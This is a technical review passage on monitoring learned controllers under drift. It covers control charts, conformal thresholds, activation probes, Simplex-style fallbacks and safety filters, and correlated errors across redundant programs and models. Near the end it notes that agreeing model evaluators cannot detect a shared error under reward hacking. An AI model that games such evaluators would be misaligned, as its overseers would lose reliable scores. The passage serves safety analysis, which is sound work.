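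Mistakes of this kind were once very common, even in teaching material. According to *Statistical Process Control*, a university research page, Alwan (1989) examined 235 datasets often used as standard examples and found misplaced control limits in about 85% of them. Ignoring correlation caused the error in nearly half of those cases.

When successive readings are correlated, engineers can widen the alarm limits, or they can subtract the predictable part of each reading and test what remains. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that if the correlation is known and stays the same, the second method detects a change in a constant disturbance to the process as easily as in independent data. The residual from a correct plant model already has the predictable part removed, because the model predicts how much of each deviation will carry over to the next step.

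But subtracting the model's predictions hides some faults. If the example plant's sensor suddenly reads 0.5 too high, the first residual jumps by 0.5. After that, the model predicts from the wrong readings, and the residual averages only −0.1. Chin and Apley call this shrinking of the residual "forecast recovery". An offset that builds up slowly never produces the initial jump. In Chin and Apley's simulations, a well-tuned chart took 5.5 samples on average to detect a step of size 1.5 in independent data, but about 130 to detect a step of the same size in the residuals of a process with a correlation of 0.9.

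Sensitivity to modelling errors has been described as one of the most serious shortcomings of control charts for correlated data. Residuals are unreliable when the model used to compute them is inaccurate, and the plant model may itself be a neural network with gaps in its training data.

### Conformal calibration

Scores from a neural network rarely follow a known distribution, so engineers can't look up a threshold in a table. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from data. Suppose engineers record 999 scores during normal operation and set the threshold at the tenth highest. If the next score comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

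This method works for any score, even if the network behind it performs badly. With $n$ recorded scores, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, so to guarantee 1 in 864,000, engineers would need to record a full day of normal operation at ten samples a second.

The argument also requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Samples from a running plant already violate this, because those taken close together resemble each other. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) set a robot monitor's threshold at a percentile of its scores in normal runs. They call this a calibration rule rather than a safety guarantee, because the conformal guarantee may not hold when scores are dependent over time or conditions change.

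A change in conditions is most harmful when engineers use the same method to put error bounds on predictions. In the example plant, bounds of about ±0.26 around the model's prediction contain 99% of the next states while the actuator is healthy. If $b$ falls to 0.5 under the steady load of 0.3, the average residual becomes 0.3, and the same bounds contain only about a third of the next states. A safety check that still relied on the 99% figure would put the chance of a state outside the bounds at 1%, when it is actually about two-thirds.

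Engineers want an alarm to trip more often after a harmful change, but a threshold set from summer data may also trip it all winter on a plant that is working properly. Recalibrating the threshold every week would stop those false alarms, but it would also gradually make a slow fault count as normal.

### Harmless novelty and hidden drift

An input monitor gives a state of 2 the same score whichever copy of the control law is running. The straight copy recovers easily from that state, but the fading copy loses control of the plant, so the alarm is needed only when the fading copy is running. Mahato and Ren point out that robots also fail after observations that look familiar, which an input monitor would not flag.

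To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, a monitor needs some measure of results. It could track how often runs fail and raise an alarm only when the rate has clearly risen. This takes time, because the bound given earlier for test scores means that a failure rate estimated from 1,000 independent runs is accurate only to within about five percentage points. The monitor also detects damage only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a product slightly off specification but not for a crash.

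Concept drift can leave the inputs looking normal. The earlier soft sensor, which estimated the state from a reading $z$ and the command $u$, is an extreme case. With a healthy actuator and a steady load of 0.5, the plant settles at $z = -0.5$ and $u = -0.5$, and its true state is zero. With a half-strength actuator and a load of 0.3, $z$ and $u$ settle at the same values, but the true state is −0.25. Once the plant has settled, no test on the average inputs can distinguish the two conditions.

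The missing information has to come from an independent measurement, such as a laboratory sample. Suppose the laboratory result has a standard deviation of 0.25, equal to the error in the example. The textbook CUSUM settings were useless at ten samples a second, but they suit laboratory sampling well. A CUSUM with these settings would detect the error after about ten samples. At one sample every 12 hours, as at the Dow plant described earlier, that takes about five days, with a false alarm about every eight months.

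### Activations inside a robot model

A network's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass to each other, might show signs of trouble before its commands do. Mahato and Ren looked for these signs in OpenVLA, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

The researchers ran the controller on five simulated tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 runs with normal images, but in only 17 when they covered part of the image with a black rectangle. They recorded the activations at one point in the network at every step, then fitted a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the steps shortly before a failure.

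The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen step from just before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen earlier step. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the failed runs with the rectangle, the best probe reached 0.972, and probes at two other layers reached 0.952 and 0.801. A method that measured how much the commands varied when the image moved slightly, without using the activations, scored 0.496.

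These scores measure how well the probe ranks steps after the event, and they would be lower in use for several reasons. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. A run with no other recorded failure counts as failing when its time runs out, so a probe that only recognised how far a run had progressed might score well. Without refitting, the probe's score fell to 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it.

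Steps just before a failure are also rare, so a probe that scores 0.972 can still raise many false alarms. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about 35% of the steps the probe flagged were among the last 15 before a failure.

The probe gave 3.32 warnings per run on normal images, even though its threshold was set from normal runs and two successive steps had to exceed it to trigger a warning. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on normal images too. But an operator who gets three warnings in a typical run will soon start ignoring them.

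The researchers also did 100 runs with changed colours and reported no failures, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on normal images. If the colour result is right, a monitor that flagged unfamiliar colours would have raised only false alarms.

An appendix describes crude live responses to a warning, such as stopping the run, sending a dummy command or repeating the last command. Mahato and Ren treat these as exploratory and did not test a controller that could recover the task. With the dummy command and the rectangle, the best layer's probe gave about ten warnings per run. The average lead time was 182 steps, although they had fitted the probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. Many of the warnings therefore seem to have had little to do with an approaching failure.

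### Predicting whether a robot can still recover

Feng and colleagues monitored the outcome of control more directly, by predicting whether a walking humanoid robot could still regain its balance if a separate balancing policy took over. In effect, their monitor estimates whether the robot is in that policy's recoverable set.

The researchers first ran the balancing policy in simulation from many starting states and recorded how close the robot came to standing still and upright within three seconds. A network, which served as the monitor, then learned to predict this result from the robot's height, tilt, speed and joint positions. Because ordinary runs contain few states on the edge of a fall, the researchers trained a second policy, the explorer, to push the robot towards unfamiliar states that it might still recover from. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that the monitor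 correctly identified after hard pushes rose from 67% to 89%, and from about 43% to 87% for the hardest group.

The balancing policy takes over when the predicted result is too poor or when the prediction is too uncertain. The uncertainty score comes from the two-network method described above. The researchers tested this on simulated walking robots, with 4,096 trials for each level of pushing. They used one healthy walking policy and one that they had degraded with noise and sensor blackouts:

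| Walking policy and longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials in which the balancing policy took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy, 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded, no push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded, 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor helped the degraded policy much more than the healthy one. Feng and colleagues report that it predicted every fall. Under the hardest pushes, it intervened in 20.2% of the healthy policy's trials, but only 12.2% would have ended in a fall, so roughly two in five interventions were unnecessary. That may be acceptable if it avoids falls, especially as the robot can resume walking after an intervention.

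The monitor raised no false alarms in undisturbed walking, which is encouraging. Other versions did far worse, including one trained with a different method that intervened in more than 86% of harmless states. Still, 4,096 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,400 trials, which could mean several false alarms a day for a robot that walks for hours.

Under the hardest pushes, the monitor gave an average of 0.58 seconds of warning, or 29 control steps. Feng and colleagues measured this from when the monitor predicted with high confidence that the balancing policy would fail to when the robot's torso hit the ground. How much warning is enough depends on what the fallback has to do. A warning this late probably can't prevent the fall, but it may leave time to soften it. The threshold for handing over to the balancing policy is much lower, so that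 handover can happen earlier.

The results also depend on the simulator. Feng and colleagues ran the monitor on a real Unitree G1 robot without retraining it, but showed the outcome only in pictures and video. They describe its predictions as uncalibrated, so when it predicts a 10% chance of failure, the robot may fall more or less often than one time in ten.

In the evidence from working plants, such as the Dow soft sensor and the oil wells described earlier, monitors detected changes after weeks or months. Engineers there have days to check an alarm against a laboratory sample or a well test, but a robot losing its balance has to respond within a fraction of a second.

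## Fallback controllers and the rules for switching to them

When there is no time for an engineer to investigate an alarm, another controller has to take over automatically. This fallback controller is usually simpler than the learned one, and engineers understand it better. It has to take over early enough to save the plant, but not so readily that the learned controller hardly ever runs.

### The Simplex architecture

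Sha and colleagues proposed the best-known arrangement, the Simplex architecture. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller proven safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

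Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, in which a system checks an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe it as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may be much better at the task, but it keeps control only while the safety conditions hold.

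The fallback has to take over while the plant is still inside the fallback's recoverable set. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. A rover moving at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. If the nearest obstacle is closer than that when the fallback takes over, the rover will hit it.

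In the example plant, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + b\,u_k$, the engineer's law $u = -0.9x$ can serve as the fallback. With full actuator strength ($b = 1$) and commands limited to ±1, it recovers from any state below 5. Suppose the decision module rejects any learned command that would take $x$ beyond 4. At $x = 3.5$, a learned command of 0 would take $x$ to 4.2, so the fallback takes over and applies −1, which brings $x$ to 3.2.

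The decision module has to predict the next state, because the plant can be recoverable now but not one step later. At 4.5 the fallback could still recover the plant, but one more command of 0 would take the state to 5.4, where no controller could. A module that didn't use the proposed command would have to assume the worst one, +1, and take over at 2.5 to keep the next state below 4.

The gap between 4 and 5 leaves room for disturbances. If a disturbance can push the plant by up to $w$ at every step, the state can reach $4 + w$ before the fallback takes over, and the recoverable limit drops to $5(1-w)$. The rule still works if $w$ is below about 0.17.

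### A fallback that has drifted

Now suppose the actuator has worn to half its strength. The recoverable limit falls from 5 to 2.5, but the decision module still uses 4. At $x = 3.5$ it again rejects the learned command and the fallback again commands −1, but the state rises to 3.7. The fallback keeps commanding −1, its maximum, but the state rises to 3.94 and then 4.23, and passes 5 three steps later.

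Drift can therefore invalidate the fallback as well as the learned controller, and the same wear may invalidate both. A weaker actuator also makes large deviations more likely, and the plant needs the fallback most during those deviations.

The fault becomes obvious only when it is too late. The module predicted 3.2 and the sensor showed 3.7, an error of 0.5, which is five times the usual disturbance. A weak actuator is hard to detect near the setpoint because the commands there are small. Engineers can test the actuator regularly with a small known command, like the probes described earlier. They can also lower the switching limit. A limit of 2 would work for any actuator strength above 0.4 if there were no disturbances, but it would take control away from the learned controller at half the current distance from the setpoint.

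### The time budget

Suppose the learned policy fails by sending 0 whatever the state. Starting from $x_0$, the state after $n$ steps is $1.2^n x_0$, so it reaches the recoverable limit $L$ after

$$n = \frac{\ln(L/x_0)}{\ln 1.2}$$

steps. From $x = 1$ with a healthy actuator, this is 8.8, so the state passes 5 on the ninth step. The fallback can still save the plant if it takes over after eight steps, at 4.3. The table gives the last step at which it can do so:

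| State when the policy fails | Healthy actuator (limit 5) | Half-strength actuator (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Already too late |

The CUSUM test described earlier needs 10.4 samples on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A monitor with that delay would usually be too late for a failure that starts at 1. The available time also has to cover computing the fallback's command and the actuator's response.

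If the CUSUM tracks the plant model's residual, it won't detect this failure, because the plant responds to a command of 0 exactly as the model predicts. The Simplex rule checks the command and doesn't need to accumulate evidence. It switches to the fallback controller after seven steps, at 3.58, because the next command of 0 would lead to 4.3. The slower CUSUM test is still useful for actuator wear, since engineers can use it to detect when the model behind the switching rule is out of date.

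### Unfamiliar inputs and predicted danger

A decision module can also switch to the fallback when the inputs look unfamiliar, without predicting danger. If the controller is a copy of the control law trained on states between −1 and 1, the module could switch whenever the state leaves that range. This rule needs no plant model and leaves several steps to spare. But like any input monitor, it would also react to unfamiliar inputs that are harmless, and it wouldn't check whether the fallback can handle the current state.

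Ward and colleagues used this kind of trigger for their simulated cave drones. One network compressed a map of the drone's surroundings, and a second model estimated how likely such surroundings were, given those in training. When the estimate fell too low, the combined controller switched from the learned planner to the slow classical one. The table gives the results in the two unfamiliar spaces, with the average time of the successful flights:

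| Controller | Pillars | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, plans the whole path | 94%, 60 s | 86%, 133 s |
| Short-range planner with learning | 71%, 28 s | 76%, 38 s |
| Combined | 92%, 51 s | 84%, 51 s |
| Short-range planner without learning | 93%, 37 s | 78%, 41 s |

The combined controller recovered most of the success that the learned planner had lost, but flights took 23 seconds longer among the pillars and 12 seconds longer in the chamber. In the chamber it was almost as reliable as the classical controller and took less than half the time. But among the pillars, the short-range planner without learning did just as well and was 14 seconds faster, so a simpler design would have been enough there. Even in the chamber, the difference between 84% and 78% could be due to chance.

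Ward and colleagues suggest two reasons why the combined controller succeeded slightly less often than the classical one. The monitor may have misjudged some surroundings, or the classical controller may fail more often when it takes over mid-flight. The switch often happened close to obstacles or in hard-to-control states, and an unfamiliarity score doesn't measure whether such a state is still recoverable.

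A trigger can also use the uncertainty in the predicted outcome of the learned model's command. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested this on a simulated local power network with 907 connection points, where a learned policy controlled generators, batteries and other equipment. Several neural networks predicted the long-term result of each command, and the uncertainty was measured by how much their predictions differed. When they differed too much, a conventional optimiser chose the command for that time step instead, within the limits on voltage and load.

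Zhang set the threshold to catch 90% of known bad states. The system then used the fallback in 75.8% of new test episodes. By a weighted measure, this removed 94.0% of the extra constraint violations that the learned policy caused in critical states compared with a reference controller. With a threshold that caught 80% of the bad states, the system used the fallback in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the extra violations. The protection is substantial, but even with the looser setting, the learned policy ran without the fallback in only 38.5% of episodes.

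The study also shows that unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide to danger. Four scores that measured only how unusual the inputs were separated unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones almost as well as the disagreement score, but they didn't predict which unfamiliar episodes would go badly. Their correlation with the policy's lost reward, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means none, was between −0.22 and −0.16, compared with 0.61 for disagreement. Their correlation with constraint violations was between 0.04 and 0.11, compared with 0.46 for disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a better trigger, but still an imprecise one, because a correlation of 0.46 leaves many episodes in the wrong order.

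### Switching by reachability

When engineers have a usable plant model, the decision module can use it to predict danger directly. Musau and colleagues did this for a one-tenth-scale racing car. For each command, the module computed every position the car could reach in the next second, given the uncertainty in the model. If any of these positions overlapped a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the fallback controller took over. The computation was limited to 25 milliseconds, and the car received a new command every 50 milliseconds.

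They tested three controllers in simulation, each in 12 settings with different speeds, obstacles and numbers of cars. Each setting had five one-minute runs. Adding up the results gives the following:

| Controller under supervision | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Conventional, follows the centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
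| Conventional, steers for the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex prevented most of the neural network's collisions, but it made the gap-following controller, the safest of the three, worse. All ten of that controller's collisions under Simplex happened at the lowest speed with the fewest cars, where it had none without Simplex. Musau and colleagues assumed their fallback was safe but didn't verify it. The fallback was a slower version of the gap-following controller, limited to 0.3 m/s, and it stopped within half a metre of an obstacle. The other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so one of them may have run into the car while it was crawling or stopped under the fallback, but the results don't establish the cause.

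The researchers also measured how allowing for uncertainty in the car's model affected the share of time the neural network was in control. When the car's position was known exactly, the network was in control 80% of the time with no uncertainty in the car's parameters and 45% of the time with 30% uncertainty. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, the same increase in uncertainty reduced the figure from 77% to 42%, and at 45% uncertainty it was below 2%. Engineers can protect the fallback against drift by assuming a wider range of plants, but the learned controller is then in control for less of the time.

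Predicting much further ahead removed all the remaining collisions in later runs, but it had a similar drawback, because the fallback was in control far more often. Even then, a collision is unavoidable from some states, for example after another car swerves into the way.

### Checking a backup plan at every step

Proving a fallback safe in advance is often the hardest part of Simplex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check during operation:

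1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
2. A backup planner, which may itself be a neural network, adds a series of commands that should bring the plant to lasting safety afterwards.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the plant stays safe, the module stores the sequence and sends its first command.
4. If the plant doesn't stay safe, or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the last sequence it stored.

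The plant always has a safe plan to follow because it starts with a checked plan, and the decision module replaces that plan only with another checked one. For this proof of safety to hold, the decision module and its plant model must be correct, but neither controller has to be.

In the example plant, this method lets the state rise above the fixed limit of 4. When the state is 3.5, a learned command of 0 would take it to 4.2. From there, nine full-strength commands would bring it down to 0.87, where the engineer's law can hold it, so the module accepts the 0 and stores those nine commands as its plan. If the learned controller then sends another 0, accepting it would take the state to 5.04, and no plan could bring it back down. The module therefore rejects that command and follows the stored plan, which takes the state to 4.04.

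However, a stored series of commands doesn't respond to new measurements. In this plant, a disturbance at the start of the nine steps would grow more than fivefold by the end, so the check has to cover every disturbance that might occur. That takes a reachability calculation instead of a single simulation. If the actuator is at half strength, the plan fails from its first step.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

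A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and makes the smallest change to its command that keeps the plant safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the upper limit of 4 in the example, it can be $h(x) = 4 - x$. At each step, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the learned one that satisfies

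$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

At each step, the state may move toward the limit by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining distance. At $x = 3.5$ that distance is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the next state must be at most 3.75, so the filter changes a command of 0 to −0.45. With $\gamma = 1$, the next state may be as high as 4, so a command of −0.2 is enough. The Simplex fallback would have sent −1.

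Small corrections disturb the learned controller less, but they leave the plant closer to danger. If the policy keeps sending 0, the filter lets the state rise to 4 and then holds it there, which takes a command of −0.8 at every step. If the actuator then loses more than a fifth of its strength, it can no longer hold the plant there. The Simplex fallback would have brought the state back towards the setpoint.

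The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the filter no longer keeps the plant safe if the problem has no solution or the solver does badly. In either case, Black-Box Simplex would still have its stored plan. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using a filter for isolated bad commands and a full switch when an assumption behind the learned controller has failed.

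### Returning control without repeated switching

In the original Simplex design, once the system switched to the fallback controller, the high-performance controller stayed off until someone turned it back on. Switching back automatically lets the system resume normal work, but a poorly designed rule can make it alternate endlessly between the two controllers.

The fading copy of the control law shows how. Starting from 2, it lets the state grow to 3.89, and its next command would take the state to 4.62. The fallback takes over and brings the state down to 3.67. If the learned copy gets control back as soon as its next command passes the check, it resumes at 3.09, but its correction is too weak and the fallback is triggered again one step later. The state then stays between about 3.1 and 4 indefinitely, so the plant remains safe but never returns to the setpoint.

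Phan and colleagues propose two stricter rules. One simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it only if the simulation triggers no further switch. In the example, a ten-step simulation would keep the fallback in control until the state had fallen to 1.70, from which the fading copy can complete the task. The other rule waits until the plant is well away from the switching boundary. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, their simulated rover brakes if its next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

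In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the second kind of rule to a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. They calculated an instability score that equals 1 at the edge of a cautious estimate of the states from which the fallback can recover. The fallback took over when the score reached 1 and returned control to the neural network when the score fell below 0.1. After someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback steadied it and the neural network resumed control.

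The demonstration left little time to spare, since the pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's output was late. To save time, Nesti and colleagues checked only the present state and skipped the one-step prediction, although they note that a full guarantee requires it. They relied on their estimate of the recoverable set being well inside the true one, and skipping the prediction caused no failure in their tests.

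Phan and colleagues also retrained the learned controller while the fallback was in charge. The controller kept proposing commands, which the system only simulated, and training penalised the unrecoverable ones. After about 71,000 updates, they tested the controller without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so these results don't show whether the controller could handle a new environment.

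The penalty proved essential in a separate test on a simulated pendulum. Phan and colleagues trained some policies on the fallback's commands in place of their own unrecoverable ones. Those policies issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained with the penalty never did. A fallback that only corrects mistakes during training may therefore fail to teach the policy to avoid them.

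### Processes with no safe stop

A rover can brake and wait, but many processes can never safely be left uncontrolled. The example plant is one of them, because its state grows whenever the actuator is off.

An insulin pump is a harder case because the fallback can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered. In Phan and colleagues' simulation of a pump for people with type 1 diabetes, the fallback could only stop the pump, so it had to act before blood sugar had fallen far. Their safety condition covers only low blood sugar. Leaving the pump off would eventually let blood sugar rise too high, so the fallback is safe only for a limited time.

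The decision to switch also depends on the insulin still active in the body, which a glucose sensor doesn't measure. Phan and colleagues assumed that the controllers knew the patient's complete state, but a real pump would have to estimate the active insulin, and an error in that estimate would shift the switching boundary. Zheng and colleagues point out that some safety properties can't be monitored in operation because they depend on hidden states or future behaviour, or take too long to compute.

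Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues defined lasting safety by their flight paths. They simulated groups of F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. A backup plan counted as safe if the aircraft kept their distance throughout and ended up flying nearly level and steadily apart. The first stored backup plan had every aircraft fly in circles that didn't cross.

The backup planner used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks on their own let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500 feet. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

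The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision period, but the aircraft started nearly a minute from the centre of the circle. A real system would need faster or parallel computation, or it would often have to rely on an older stored plan. The aircraft model also included no disturbances, so a margin of half a foot is little evidence of how the system would perform in real flight.

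### Sensors shared with the failed controller

A fallback that uses the same sensor as the learned controller can fail with it. If the example plant's sensor reads 2 too low, the decision module, whose limit is 4, won't switch until the true state reaches 6. The plant may be beyond recovery by then. The fallback will also push too weakly once the reading falls below about 1.

In Nesti and colleagues' second experiment, a neural network drove a real rover down a corridor. A weakness of the setup is that the network, the monitor and the fallback all used distances from the same laser scanner. The system limited the rover's speed as it approached a wall or obstacle, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. It also limited the speed during a simulated attack that doubled the network's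 speed commands.

These tests show that the fallback can limit the effects of a bad command. However, none of the three components would detect an obstacle that the scanner missed. The researchers kept the fallback independent of the camera because laser distance measurements are more reliable than estimates from images. They also ran the safety functions in a separate software partition, which protects those functions if the network's software crashes or an attacker takes it over, but not if the scanner is faulty.

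The power-network fallback would have the same problem in operation. Its optimiser needs the present voltages and loads as inputs, so a false measurement that caused an error in the policy's output could also cause one in the optimiser's.

### Handing over to people

People sometimes serve as the final fallback. After Nesti and colleagues' rover came to a full stop, an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. This is a reasonable task for a person because the operator had time to look while the rover was stationary.

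It is much harder for a person to take over a plant in motion. At ten steps a second, the example plant would run 30 steps in the three seconds that the FAA's guidance allowed for pilots to react. A deviation would grow about 240-fold in that time, so even a state of 0.03 would become unrecoverable. The 737 MAX flights showed that a crew may need far longer than three seconds.

Operators also need practice to take over well. The better the learned controller works, the less often they control the plant themselves, and the cases that reach them are the ones the automation couldn't handle. Regular sessions of manual control can keep them in practice, though these reduce performance somewhat. Reducing the number of handovers could save labour, but *Physical AI* notes that withholding help a robot needs can undermine its safety.

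An automatic fallback can also give the operator time to respond. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fast aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person steps in. The fallback then needs to keep the plant safe for minutes rather than only the first few seconds. In the example plant, it would have to keep working despite any steady load or actuator wear that developed while the operator worked out what had gone wrong.

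## Redundancy and shared failures

A fallback controller that reads the same sensor as the learned controller can fail along with it. The same problem limits redundancy, which means installing extra components so that a system keeps working when one fails. Duplication works well against random hardware faults. Two pumps, for example, wear at different rates, so they rarely break in the same hour. But every copy of a component contains the same design errors, and the input that triggers an error often reaches all the copies at once. Ariane 5 lost both of its inertial reference systems this way.

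### The arithmetic of common causes

When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, collect definitions from several industries. The nuclear definition requires the failures to happen within a short time of each other, while NASA's includes any that happen during the same mission. By NASA's definition, two probes that foul in the same dirty water have a common-cause failure even if they fail weeks apart.

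Suppose each channel, meaning a complete set of sensor and computer, fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, two channels fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects every channel. The chance that both fail is then

$$0.0001 + 0.0009^2 \approx 0.0001$$

or about once in 10,000 demands. Adding a third channel barely changes this:

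| Arrangement | Failures if all are independent | Failures if 10% have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, both must fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Three channels, at least two must fail | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Three channels, all must fail | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would make the two-channel system about nine times as reliable, which is a much larger improvement than adding a third channel would give.

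The shared fraction is hard to measure when failures are rare. Engineers would need about three million demands without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability required of life-critical software.

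### Independently written programs

Conventional software has this problem too. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, so that a vote among the versions can overrule one team's mistake. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases.

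Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't think the specification caused these faults.

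Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion was only that N-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently, not that they never work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

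Much of that gain came from outvoting one poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures. The vote never failed in 68% of the possible trios. The other trios averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program when the poor one is included, because at least two members made the same mistake. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

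### Separately trained models

Copies of one trained network offer no protection against its errors, because they all give the same output for the same input. Training several networks separately helps only if they make different mistakes. At a state of 2, the straight, flat and fading copies of the engineer's law command −1, −0.9 and −0.33. The middle value, −0.9, brings the example plant back. Nothing in the training records could rule out two of the three copies fading. The middle value would then have been −0.33, and the plant would have run away.

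Recent measurements suggest that shared mistakes are common, although most of these measurements come from fields other than control. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

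*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured numerical forecasting errors in three language models from different companies. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. Averaging three estimates whose errors have the same typical size and a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error by only about 8%, rather than the 42% expected with independent errors.

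Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten types of model on the same data to identify land cover from aerial images. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If each model had been wrong 30% of the time and the errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Most of these errors confused classes that looked similar in the measured light, so the problem was in the data rather than in any one design.

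Of these measurements, the closest to control comes from simulated driving. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) calculated how often at least one detector in a group was right. One detector from the YOLO family scored 81%. Adding another YOLO model raised this only to 84% or 85%, while adding a differently designed one, FCOS, raised it to 92%. Five different models using one camera reached 96%, and one model using five cameras reached 90%. Adding a different design therefore helped more than adding another YOLO model, but it did not eliminate shared errors.

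### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between models can't reveal an error that they all share. Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is $x$. Each has its own error, $e_1$ or $e_2$, and both have a shared error $c$. The difference between their estimates is

$$(x + c + e_1) - (x + c + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

The shared error cancels out, however large it is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that score other models' answers, and finds that detecting such an error requires an outside reference or further assumptions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared simple classifiers that read the internal activations of different models, and found that disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate classifier's mistakes.

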